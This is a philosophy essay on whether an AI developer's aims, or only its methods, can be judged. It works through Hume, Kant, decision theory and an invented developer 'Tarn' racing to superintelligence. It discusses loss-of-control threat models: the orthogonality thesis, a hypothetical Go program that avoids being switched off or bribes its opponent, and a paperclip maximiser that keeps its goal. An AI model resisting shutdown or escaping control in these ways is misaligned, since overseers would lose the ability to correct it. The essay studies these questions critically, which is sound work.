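# Can an AI developer's aims be judged, or only its methods?

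## What it means to judge an AI developer's aims

Some AI developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some aim further, at superintelligence, which would greatly exceed people across most of those tasks, and some want to get there first. Whether an outsider can judge such an aim, or only the methods a developer uses to pursue it, is a question in the philosophy of practical reason, which studies reasoning about what to do.

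The safety rules that developers write for themselves deal mostly with methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these voluntary frameworks as covering which dangerous abilities a company will test for and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. Some critics object to the aims as well. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to give up AGI as the field's guiding goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue against a race between countries to build superintelligence first, because at most one party could win, the race could set off a war, and humanity could lose control of the result. A company's defender can reply that its goals are its own business, and that outsiders may ask only whether it pursues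 them competently and safely. To judge between the two sides, we need to know which aim the critic objects to and what the critic thinks is wrong with it.

### Which aim, and whose

A developer's objective is what the company or its staff aim at, while a system's objective is what they train or instruct an AI system to achieve. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) illustrates how much the two can differ with the example of an engineer who builds a system that looks at an X-ray and gives advice about pneumonia. She wants the advice to be good, and her idea of good advice may come from the doctors who will use the system, the hospital that buys it or the software company that employs her. But she has to train the system to meet a narrower objective, a loss function, which is a formula that scores the model's errors. Training adjusts the model to lower that score. Even if her idea of good advice is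 right, she can choose a formula that produces bad advice.

With general-purpose systems the gap is wider. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that a training algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function, and nobody has one for "truthful, fair and helpful". Developers therefore train a second model on human or AI feedback to stand in for what they want, and they train the main system in several stages, each with its own objective. What the system learns may also differ from what its designers intended. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that calling this result the system's desire or ambition can hide the causes of its behaviour. These problems matter for safety, but a badly chosen formula is a failure of execution and leaves open whether the developer's aim was right.

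A developer also makes choices at several levels, from top to bottom: its mission, or the general purpose it professes; whether to build a certain kind of system at all; the research target, which defines success for staff; and the training objective it gives the system. A criticism of one level need not apply to the next. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mostly criticize the research target. They object to OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, because it substitutes economic value for scientific and social merit, and to the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks. Yet if the field must have one unifying goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings, which many companies would happily adopt as their mission.

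### Ends, means and two kinds of imperative

An end is what an agent sets out to bring about. A final end is one the agent pursues for its own sake. A means is an action the agent takes because it helps to bring about an end, and an action can help in ways other than causing the end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), playing one measure is a means to playing a sonata because it is part of it, registering for a conference is a means to attending because it meets a precondition, and vaccination can be a means to finishing the school year because it prevents an illness.

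The same aim can be final for one person and instrumental for another. Two researchers at one laboratory might both work towards AGI, one because he has wanted since childhood to see a machine think, and the other because she wants a cure for her brother's disease and believes AGI is the fastest route. If someone else found the cure, only she would lose her reason to continue. Their daily work might not reveal the difference. In business ethics, stakeholder theorists hold that managers should balance the interests of everyone with a stake in a firm, and they have defended that aim both as good strategy for the firm and as a matter of justice.

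Commands divide in a similar way. "Leave the house by eight" is a hypothetical imperative if its only purpose is to help you catch the 8.15 train. If you give up on the train, the command no longer applies. "Don't borrow money on a promise you know you won't keep" is, on most people's understanding, a categorical imperative, because it applies even if you have no interest in being honest. Neither sentence contains an "if", so you can't tell them apart by their grammar. The difference is whether the command applies because of an end the agent has or regardless of the agent's ends.

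The terms "hypothetical" and "categorical" imperative come from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. He classed advice about one's own happiness as hypothetical, even though he thought every human being has happiness as an end, so an imperative does not become categorical merely because everyone shares its end. He also saw that we can learn little about an end from a hypothetical imperative. The instructions a physician follows to cure a patient and those a poisoner follows to kill reliably are, as instructions, "of equal worth". Kant complained that parents take such trouble over their children's skills that they commonly neglect to correct the children's judgement about which ends are worth having.

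### Companies as agents

A company has no mind or body, so it is fair to ask whether it has aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* traces the philosophical dispute to Peter French, who argued in 1979 that firms act intentionally because they have internal structures for making decisions. He first concluded that firms are full moral persons, but later held only that they are moral agents. Manuel Velasquez answered that a corporation can act but cannot bear responsibility, since its members bring its actions about. Others deny that a firm can form an intention. They may be right if an intention is a mental state like a belief or a desire. But if it is a plan that an agent adopts and then acts on, a company can have one, and this definition is enough for most of what follows. In this sense, a company has an aim when it has settled on it through its procedures and its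 budgets, hiring and schedules follow.

A company's aims can also differ from those of the people in it. The most obvious case is an engineer who works there for the salary. Christian List and Philip Pettit have a stronger argument, based on what philosophers call the discursive dilemma. An invented AI developer, Tarn, can illustrate it. Tarn's board of three directors has agreed to try to build superintelligence first if, and only if, a rival is close behind and Tarn can control what it builds.

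| | Is a rival close behind? | Can Tarn control what it builds? | Should Tarn try to be first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | yes | yes | yes |
| Second director | yes | no | no |
| Third director | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The board votes on the two factual questions, gets a majority for each, and applies its rule. Tarn now intends to be first, although two of its three directors think it should not try. Someone who doubts that companies are agents can still treat any judgment of Tarn as a judgment of the people who set its course. John Hasnas, who has this doubt, points out that the law can regulate a firm and make it pay restitution without treating it as morally responsible. But the doubter then has to say which director holds the aim being criticised, and only one of the three favours it.

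### The decision Tarn has not made

Tarn intends to build superintelligence before any rival. It believes it will succeed only if it decides now to skip a test for dangerous capabilities, but it has not decided to do so.

Developers run such tests to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods. Automated tests ask the model large sets of questions. One of them, LAB-Bench, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as reading scientific figures and manipulating DNA sequences. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of the model. Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. In one trial from March 2026, some novices worked on biosecurity questions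 with access to several leading models, while others had only ordinary internet search. Suppose Tarn's test is an uplift trial that would take weeks Tarn thinks it cannot spare. Companies' safety frameworks commonly call for testing a model's capabilities before choosing safeguards, so a company that skips the test may not know which safeguards it needs.

Tarn lacks means-end coherence because it intends an end while refusing what it believes necessary for it. Small changes to the example would remove this fault, as cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. A traveller who intends to reach Alaska can coherently decline to fly if she thinks she could go by sea, so Tarn must believe that skipping the test is necessary and not just one way to win. A student who intends to earn a doctorate need not yet intend to file the final paperwork, so Tarn must believe that the decision cannot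 wait. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she does, but she must intend to use her instruments. Tarn must likewise believe that its own decision to skip the test is necessary, and not simply that the test will go undone.

It also matters that Tarn *intends* to be first, because a company that would merely like to win is harder to find at fault. Someone who is nearly sure of arriving late may reasonably keep punctuality as a goal, something to try for, without intending to be on time.

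### Four kinds of verdict

So far the only charge against Tarn is incoherence. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, describe this as a fault in a combination of attitudes, which a critic can detect without judging any one of them. An enthusiast for superintelligence and someone who dreads it can agree that Tarn's attitudes clash, and that Tarn could resolve the clash by deciding to skip the test, giving up its intention to be first, or giving up its belief that skipping is necessary. But an agent can become coherent without improving its aims. Kiesewetter and Worsnip borrow Stephen Darwall's case of Jo, who intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, believes that this means using a cleaver, and does not intend to use one. Jo could resolve the incoherence by deciding to use the cleaver.

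A second charge is that reasons do not support the aim. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an aim. A person who bets her life savings on a horse race may be perfectly coherent even though the reasons weigh heavily against the bet. The force of this charge depends on where reasons come from. Desire-based theories hold that reasons depend on what the agent most fundamentally wants, while value-based theories hold that they depend on what is worth pursuing, whether or not the agent wants it. The Stanford entry gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. Desire-based theories, in the simple form the entry gives them, imply that he ought to press it, and a value-based theory presumably does not. An agent can also be unaware of a reason without being foolish. A man who mixes petrol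 with tonic, thinking the petrol is gin, has reason not to drink the mixture, but he isn't being foolish. Similarly, Tarn might have good evidence that it can control a superintelligence and still be wrong, so a critic should say whether the complaint is about the facts or about how Tarn handled its evidence.

Calling an aim morally wrong is a separate criticism. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers quoted in the debate over racing think whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. If Tarn wanted to be first for that purpose, its aim might be consistent with everything else it wanted and still wrong everyone who would have to live under its rule. Philosophers disagree about whether the aim would then also be irrational.

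Finally, an aim may be illegitimate or unlawful. Legitimacy depends on who is entitled to choose the aim. Even if an aim would be good for everybody, no company may have the standing to pursue it on everybody's behalf. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask who gets to shape research goals as well as which goals are worthwhile. Lawfulness depends on the place and the date. The European Union's AI Act imposes transparency, copyright and safety duties on developers of general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them, these laws govern how a company builds and what it discloses, and neither forbids aiming to be first. Skipping evaluations, however, would depart from the EU's code of practice, which lists them among the risk-management practices for the most advanced models.

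### Permitted, open to criticism, required

Verdicts differ in strength as well as in kind. An aim is permitted when the agent may either have it or not. Way's example, in *Instrumental Rationality*, is a choice between the beach and the mountains, where both are worth doing and neither is something you ought to do. An aim is open to criticism when the agent makes a mistake or commits a wrong in having it, which covers everything from a poor bet to an atrocity. A reason against an aim is not enough to make it open to criticism, since stronger reasons may outweigh it. An aim is required when the agent is at fault for lacking it. The demand that Tarn give up the race is a strong claim of this last sort, because it requires Tarn to drop the aim.

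People can criticise an aim even if reason does not require any particular final end, though it is easy to infer otherwise. The Stanford entry warns against a closely related mistake. Even a desire-based theorist can criticise what an agent intends to bring about, if it wouldn't satisfy the agent's strongest desires. Suppose that Tarn's founders most want to cure disease and that racing would delay the cures. The theorist can then criticise the race without taking a view on whether curing disease is worthwhile. A desire-based theory can also apply to final ends, since, as Way points out, its defenders may say that wanting to do something for its own sake gives you a reason to do it.

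Four positions in the philosophy of practical reason differ over how far final ends can be judged. Instrumentalists, inspired by David Hume, hold that practical reason can be used to assess means but never final ends. Kantians hold that reason requires every rational agent to have certain ends, whatever that agent wants. Defenders of value-based theories hold that ends should be judged by whether they are worth pursuing, so an agent can be wrong about a final end even when the agent wants it. A fourth group holds that people can correct their ends through deliberation, because they often work out what they really want, and whether to keep wanting it, only while deciding how to get it.

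## The view that reason judges only means

Suppose one of Tarn's founders wants a superintelligence to exist because she would like there to be a greater mind than ours, and she has no further purpose for it. An instrumentalist thinks her critics can argue only that she has the facts wrong or that her plan will fail. On this view, if her facts and plan are sound, no proof or experiment could show that her desire is a mistake. The view is attractive because it explains why people who share a goal can often settle their disputes with evidence, while people who want different things talk past each other. It also doesn't require values that exist whether or not anybody wants anything.

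### Hume's argument

The classic source is *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason and passion do not struggle against each other. Moralists of his time often described such a struggle and urged people to side with reason. His "passions" include every kind of desire, aversion and emotion, whether calm or violent.

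Hume begins with what moves people to act. Some reasoning concerns abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and it affects conduct only when it serves a purpose. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Other reasoning concerns causes and effects. Someone who expects pleasure or pain from a thing feels drawn to it or repelled by it, and then reasons about what would bring it about or prevent it. Someone who cared about neither the cause nor the effect would be unmoved by learning that one produces the other. So reasoning directs an impulse that comes from elsewhere. Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. This is why he says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

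His other argument matters more for judging aims, since it concerns what reason can find fault with. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, gives the fuller version:

1. Reason discovers truth and falsehood.
2. Truth and falsehood consist in agreement or disagreement with the relations between ideas or with matters of fact.
3. Passions, volitions and actions represent nothing, so they cannot agree or disagree with anything in this way.
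4. Passions, volitions and actions are therefore neither true nor false.
5. So they are neither contrary to reason nor in conformity with it.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. A belief that a bridge is safe describes the bridge, and it is false if the bridge is unsafe. In Hume's view, anger doesn't describe anything. It is a condition a person is in, like being thirsty or "more than five foot high". If wanting to be first is also a condition of this kind, nobody can refute it, because it makes no claim that could be false.

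Hume allows that people call a passion unreasonable in two cases: when it rests on a false belief that something exists, and when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. In both, he thinks, the fault lies in the judgement and not in the passion. For example, someone who wants a piece of fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops wanting it when he is convinced that it isn't. Hume holds that, without some such error, a man does nothing contrary to reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, or if he accepts his own ruin to spare a stranger slight unease.

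He also explains why this sounds wrong. Some passions, such as kindness to children or a general liking for what is good, are so calm that people barely feel them and mistake their influence for that of reason. Someone who thinks reason condemns the man with the scratched finger is really noticing her own benevolence.

The weak point is the first premise, which takes a very narrow view of reason. A critic can grant that desires are neither true nor false and still deny that reason only discovers truths. Reasoning also seems to include weighing the considerations for and against an action, and a desire might be assessed that way even if it does not describe anything. The argument about motivation also proves less than it may appear to. If it is sound, no criticism will move Tarn unless it touches something Tarn already cares about, but a criticism can be correct without moving Tarn.

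### A sceptic about means as well

Instrumentalists claim Hume as their founder, but he may have been more radical than they are. Step 3 of his argument covers volitions and actions as well as passions. If choosing an end cannot be contrary to reason, refusing the means to it cannot be either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard have therefore read him as a sceptic about practical reason in general, though Kieran Setiya has objected. The sceptical reading fits Hume's claim that a person can prefer what he admits is his lesser good without acting contrary to reason.

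John Broome describes a hotel guest who intends to live and knows that the building is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. Yet the guest sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He seems as irrational as anyone could be, but he has no false beliefs, so Hume's account does not count him as irrational. The account also counts some people as irrational who are not. A driver who takes a motorway because he intends to go to Memphis and wrongly believes it leads there is mistaken about the road, but his intentions fit his beliefs.

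Tarn is like the hotel guest. It intends to win and believes that to win it must decide now to skip the test, but it doesn't decide to. An instrumentalist needs a principle that Hume did not supply even to call Tarn incoherent.

### What a desire-based critic can say

Many modern instrumentalists hold a desire-based theory, on which desires give agents reasons to act. In the Stanford entry's version, agents have reason to do what would best satisfy their strongest present intrinsic desires, considered together. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. One version of the theory bases these reasons on what agents believe about their circumstances, and another on what the circumstances actually are. Bernard Williams defended a related view, that a person's reasons must connect with motives the person already has.

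Unlike Hume, a desire-based theorist can tell people that they have no good reason to do what they intend. For example, a smoker may want health above everything else but reach for a cigarette out of habit. His intention to light the cigarette fits his intention to smoke, but neither serves what he most wants.

A critic can therefore find fault with Tarn without questioning what it ultimately wants. Tarn may want to be first only because it believes that a rival is six months behind. If the rival does not exist, the aim has lost its point, as Hume's longing for the fruit did. Tarn's aims may also conflict. It may intend both to be first and never to train a system it can't control, while believing that it can't do both. The critic can then tell Tarn that it must give something up and leave the choice to Tarn.

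The most serious charge is that the aim defeats something Tarn's people want more, such as curing disease or living to see their children grow up. Rendall and colleagues' case against racing can work the same way, because governments that already dread war and loss of control need no new values to see why a race might be a mistake. This kind of criticism is also the most likely to persuade, because it appeals to what the listener already cares about.

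However, this depends on the person having the relevant desires. Suppose the founder who wants a greater mind to exist would gladly see humanity disappear to make room for it. If this is her strongest desire and racing would satisfy it, a desire-based theory implies that she has reason to race. Her opponents can vote for laws against her project and call her monstrous, but under that theory they cannot say that she has overlooked a reason.

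Tarn can have intentions, but it is doubtful whether a company wants anything for its own sake. If only people do, Tarn's reasons must come from its directors, staff and owners, who want different things. Anyone who defends a developer as competently pursuing its own ends then needs to specify whose ends they are.

A desire-based theorist who says that practical reason is "only instrumental" is committed to the view that every reason for an action is that it would help bring about something the agent wants, and that reflecting on ultimate ends is just finding out what one wants. The slogan cannot mean that refusing the means to one's ends is the only way to be incoherent in practical matters, because it is also incoherent to intend two things one believes to be incompatible, or to refuse to intend what one believes one ought to do. The desire-based view leaves out a kind of reason that many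 people think they have. A woman may keep a promise to her dead father to honour him, without supposing that keeping it will bring about anything.

### Keeping ends out of science

Social scientists had their own reasons for confining themselves to means. The German sociologist Max Weber argued in a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, and later in his lecture *Science as a Vocation*, that an empirical science can establish what is the case and what would follow from an action, but that these findings cannot determine what to value. Scientists can tell someone whether a plan will work, what side effects it will have and what else the person values would have to be sacrificed. They can also identify the ultimate values behind an aim and check whether these are consistent, but the person still has to make the choice and answer for it. Weber also wanted this restraint in teaching, because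 students have to listen to a professor and cannot answer back. He thought that professors who preached politics in the lecture room were abusing their position.

The British economist Lionel Robbins drew a similar line in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He defined economics as the study of behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means that have alternative uses. Economists can work out how someone who wants both income and leisure might divide the day, but as economists they have no view on how much of either anyone should want. Robbins thought analysis could often resolve a disagreement about means, such as one about the effects of a change in interest rates. He described a disagreement about ends as a case of "thy blood or mine", or of live and let live if less was at stake. He saw no room for argument between two people who disagreed about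 whether charging interest was immoral, if both understood what they were talking about.

Weber makes a strong case about what scientists may claim to have shown. An uplift trial can measure how much a model helps novices with biosecurity questions, but not how much danger Tarn should accept for the sake of winning. An evaluator who announces that Tarn should not be in the race has gone beyond her data, though she may still be right, and she may have good arguments that are not scientific findings. Weber himself expected people to think hard about their ultimate commitments. Robbins was more pessimistic, but his own example, the morality of lending at interest, counts against him. People have argued about it for centuries, for instance over what a lender does to earn the money and whether a desperate borrower really consents, and some of them have changed their minds.

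### Achilles and the tortoise

A more ambitious argument gives means-end reasoning a special status within reason. It adapts a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which Achilles and a tortoise discuss a proof in geometry. The first premise is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and the second is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion is that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise accepts both premises and asks why he has to accept the conclusion. Achilles offers him another premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too and still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises forever without getting anywhere, because the tortoise would still have to infer the conclusion from the premises, however many he accepts.

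People can fail to act in much the same way. Tarn has an end and believes that certain means are necessary to it, but doesn't decide to take them. An adviser might suggest that Tarn also adopt the end of doing whatever its ends require. Tarn agrees, but now it has two ends and isn't taking the means to either.

Peter Railton concludes that we can't regard means-end rationality as just one more end, which we could drop if we liked. He adds that someone who asks why she should be rational is already asking what it would do for her ends. James Dreier goes further in "Humean Doubts about Categorical Imperatives", a chapter of Millgram's *Varieties of practical reasoning* (2001). He argues that we could not give a reason to somebody who refused to reason from ends to means, just as Achilles cannot give the tortoise a reason to believe anything by supplying premises. He infers that nobody can be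 receptive to reasons without accepting means-end rationality, and concludes that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental.

The premise may be true, but it doesn't establish which ends we have reason to pursue. Similarly, a person has to understand grammar to be told the news, but grammar doesn't determine what the news is. Kantians and value-based theorists also expect agents to take the means to their ends, so they can accept everything Dreier says about receptiveness and still disagree with him about ends. The comparison with belief also counts against him. As Troy Jollimore points out, the available evidence may give the tortoise a reason to believe a conclusion whether or not he is disposed to draw it. If so, what makes something a reason is different from what someone needs in order to respond to it.

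Philosophers who reject instrumentalism also use the regress. Korsgaard, for example, has used it against realists, who think there are facts about what we ought to do. She argues that if someone asks why they should apply such a fact to their actions, citing another fact of the same kind invites the same question. Realists reply that anyone who asks this has not understood what the facts are, because for a fact to be normative is for it to require something of you.

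### Whether a rule about means can stand alone

Korsgaard also attacks instrumentalism directly. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she argues that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if other norms direct us to adopt certain ends.

If you have reason to pursue an end, you have reason to take the means to it. This rule only passes reasons from ends to means, so it can't give anyone a reason to act unless they already have reason to pursue some end. An instrumentalist therefore has to say where those reasons come from. She may say that you have reason to pursue whatever you most want. That view is intelligible, but it is a view about which ends give us reasons, not a rule about means.

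Hampton raised a related objection. If you ought to take the means to your ends whether or not you want to be rational, then at least one demand applies to you regardless of your desires. Instrumentalists complain that the moral demands Kantians defend are mysterious because they apply in this way. But if instrumentalists accept this demand about means, they need a principled reason to reject the others.

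Stephen Finlay answers, in *Against All Reason?* (2009), that there is no such norm to accept. A genuine norm about means would have to be one that we could reasonably expect people to follow and that they could also violate. He surveys the versions that Henry Sidgwick, Hampton and Korsgaard proposed and finds that none meets both conditions. Finlay also defends the view that means-end incoherence is impossible, because someone who does not will the means does not really will the end. On this view, Tarn never intended to be first, but only thought it did or would have liked to. Desires can then account for our reasons without any rule of reason about means. A drawback of Finlay's answer is that it requires us to say that the guest on the windowsill did not intend to live.

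In *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Donald Hubin addresses the charge that instrumentalism can pass reasons on but cannot originate any. He compares the instrumentalist, as critics see him, to the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who commands only what would happen anyway. Nobody disobeys this king, but he has no authority. The comparison is unfair to a desire-based theorist. According to the theory, a smoker who wants health above all has no reason to smoke the cigarette he is about to light, so the theory allows criticism of at least some of what people do.

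Korsgaard and Hampton have a good case against anyone who thinks that practical reason consists only of a rule about means. Their objection is weaker against a desire-based theory whose defenders admit they are making a claim about ends and argue for it. The objection also does not show that any particular end is required. To show that, Korsgaard relies on a further theory, which grounds requirements in the agent's own will.

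### The rational agent in AI

Researchers in artificial intelligence built something like instrumentalism into their definition of a rational agent. In the standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a rational agent does whatever it expects to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The designer supplies the measure. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, trace this conception to classical decision theory, in which a rational agent maximises expected utility. The expected utility of an action *a* is

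EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *o*, U(*o*) is a number for how much the agent values that outcome, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes.

The formula doesn't specify which values an agent should put into it. Suppose Tarn is choosing between racing and holding back to run every test, and reduces the future to three outcomes. The numbers are invented.

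| Outcome | Probability if Tarn races | Probability if Tarn holds back | Utility on scale A | Utility on scale B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn is first and keeps control | 60% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| A rival is first | 30% | 78% | 0 | 0 |
| Tarn loses control of what it builds | 10% | 2% | 0 | −20 |

On scale A, racing has an expected utility of 0.6 and holding back has 0.2, so Tarn should race. On scale B, racing has −1.4 and holding back has −0.2, so Tarn should hold back. The probabilities are the same on both scales, so the answer depends on how bad it would be to lose control, and decision theory takes that number as given.

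Textbook models of agents also treat the goal as given. Müller and Cannon note that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, has no way to revise its reward function, the formula that scores its success. They also cite Olav Vassend, who finds it puzzling that decision theorists have worked out how an agent should update its probabilities but have almost completely neglected the possibility of updating its utilities, which the mathematics does not forbid.

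Russell has since criticised this approach, which he calls the "standard model", in which people build optimising machines, give them objectives and let them go. He objects that we are bad at stating what we want. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and got exactly that. Russell proposes building machines that pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. This uncertainty gives a machine an incentive to ask us before acting and to let us switch it off.

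This changes the engineering much more than the philosophy. Russell objects to the standard model because it serves human ends badly, which is an objection to means. His machine would learn our ends by studying us instead of receiving them as a formula, but it would still largely accept them as they are. He does make an exception for helping one person harm others.

### Almost any goal with any intelligence

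The best-known Humean-sounding idea in the literature on AI risk is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at instrumental reasoning. A very capable machine might therefore devote itself to counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis matters because it removes the comforting hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that it ought to be good.

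Bostrom says that Hume's view can support the thesis but that the thesis does not depend on it. If beliefs alone can never motivate, learning about right and wrong will not by itself change a machine's goals. But someone who thinks that beliefs sometimes motivate can also accept the thesis, since the thesis is only that such combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle.

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for existential risk from AI misuses the thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. As they reconstruct it, the argument combines this thesis with a second premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which humans have and a superintelligent AI would have more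 of. The premise about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to a goal without reflecting on it. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a machine that greatly exceeded us in every respect should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. Those who warn of catastrophe expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why the same program could never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it can think far enough outside the game to consider bribery, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it must stop there. A narrower program couldn't have such thoughts, but it also couldn't reason about off switches or banks. AlphaGo is a program of this kind, and it threatens nobody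 even though it already plays better than any human.

The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He grants that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but asks what standard it would use to judge them. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might consider preserving ecosystems instead. It would still have its original goal while comparing the two, so it would judge each by how many paperclips would result. It would nearly always keep the goal it has. One odd exception is if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the first machine changed its goal, and promised it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The first machine would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

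Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go program could consider whether killing everybody has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, and an intelligent machine avoids false conclusions. Häggström recognizes that this reply works only if terms such as "better" always refer to the machine's own goal. He allows that a superintelligence might give up making paperclips if three contested claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that discovering them would compel the agent to act on them. He doubts this combination, which he calls a "Tall Order", but does not rule it out. He also admits that his defence of stable goals is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have such a goal.

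The exchange leaves the orthogonality thesis fairly plausible as a claim about what is possible. If someone could build a machine that judged every proposal by how many paperclips it expected to get, making the machine more intelligent would not obviously change how it judged. Müller and Cannon raise a better question about the machines that people will actually build. Developers do not write a single goal into a general-purpose system. Whether such a system would defend its first goal or reconsider it depends on what training has produced, and cannot be inferred from the thesis.

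### Machines that reason about ends

Some philosophers think AI researchers should give up the instrumental conception. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) welcome Russell's proposal but say he should have gone further. If people wanted something pointless, his machine would help them get it, and on his account it would count as intelligent for doing so. Wright and Sparks think a machine is intelligent only if it does what there is good reason to do. They want machines that respond to normative reasons for adopting ends, though they don't claim that machines could have the freedom Kant thought morality requires.

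The philosophers Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, describe Ebenezer, who is obsessed with money and neglects his friends and all his other interests. His preferences are consistent, so an assistant that follows the economists' model of rationality would check that he prefers money to everything else and then help him get it. An assistant that follows a model derived from Aristotle would treat his goal as bad because it is destroying his life. Another character, Sherlock, takes drugs against his own better judgement. The economic assistant would detect this inconsistency, but either quitting or no longer minding would remove it, and consistency alone gives the assistant no reason to help him quit instead.

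Sparks and Wright acknowledge that a machine that corrected people's ends might be an insufferable busybody or worse, and that reasonable people disagree about what makes a life go well. They suggest that it might be enough for the machine to leave people's choices alone and refuse only when they want help harming others. Even this would require the machine to judge some ends. They add that whole societies can want bad things, so averaging everyone's preferences doesn't protect against bad ends.

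Their examples seriously challenge the idea that consistency is all we should want from an assistant. Their claim about the word "intelligent" is less helpful. A machine that pursued a pointless end with enormous skill would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it intelligent, and people who study such dangers need some word for the skill. If we built machines to judge our ends, we would have to make some judgements about ends ourselves to find out whether the machines judged well.

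### From possible goals to acceptable ones

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not imply that "any goal is as good as any other", though Müller and Cannon add this when they explain it. A brilliant man can believe that the moon landings were faked, which shows that intelligence does not guarantee true beliefs, but nobody concludes that his belief is as good as any other. Likewise, a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal, and that goal could still be terrible. People who warn about such a machine rely on their readers to see this.

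"Any goal is possible" implies "no goal can be criticised" only if legitimate criticism of a goal must be able to persuade every sufficiently intelligent agent to abandon it. Hume did not believe that criticism had to meet this standard. He thought that actions could be "laudable or blameable" even though they could not be reasonable or unreasonable. He also thought that errors about means were mostly innocent, and that people who make them deserve more pity than blame. To show that blame has another source, he describes a sapling that grows from the seed of an oak until it is taller than its parent and kills it. The relation between the two trees is the same as in the murder of a parent, yet nobody accuses the sapling of a crime. Hume concludes that we recognise the murderer's guilt by feeling, because reason discovers only relations and facts.

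A follower of Hume can therefore condemn Tarn's aim as fiercely as anyone while denying that Tarn has made an error of reasoning. Häggström is a modern example. Müller and Cannon suggest that defenders of the risk argument could fall back on relativism and say that nobody can discuss whose ethics is better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is highly sceptical that there are objective moral truths, yet he says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily.

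It would be equally hasty to infer anything about a developer's own objective from how it specifies a system's objective. A chess program cannot ask whether chess is worth playing, because its designers left that question out, but the designers could ask it. Tarn's directors chose Tarn's aim by arguing and voting, and they could meet again next week and change it. Two of the three think Tarn should not pursue it. Häggström leaves open whether human beings have final goals, and he describes people as trying one aim after another until something suits them. He regards this as a kind of confusion that a paperclip maximiser would not share. Whether or not it is confusion, it makes a theory of machines with fixed objectives a poor guide to whether people can reason about their own. And if Tarn took Wright and Sparks's advice and built a machine that refused to pursue pointless ends, its directors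 would still have to decide whether racing to build that machine was itself pointless.

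## The view that some ends are required of every rational agent

Suppose again that one of Tarn's founders would gladly see humanity disappear to make room for a greater mind. On a desire-based theory, her critics may be unable to say that she has overlooked a reason against her aim. Kantians think they can. They argue that every agent, whatever it wants, has to treat other people as limiting what it may aim at, and that anyone can work this out by thinking about what choosing and acting involve. The founder can't deny that she acts, but it is hard for Kantians to show from this that other people matter, which she does deny.

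### A command with no conditions

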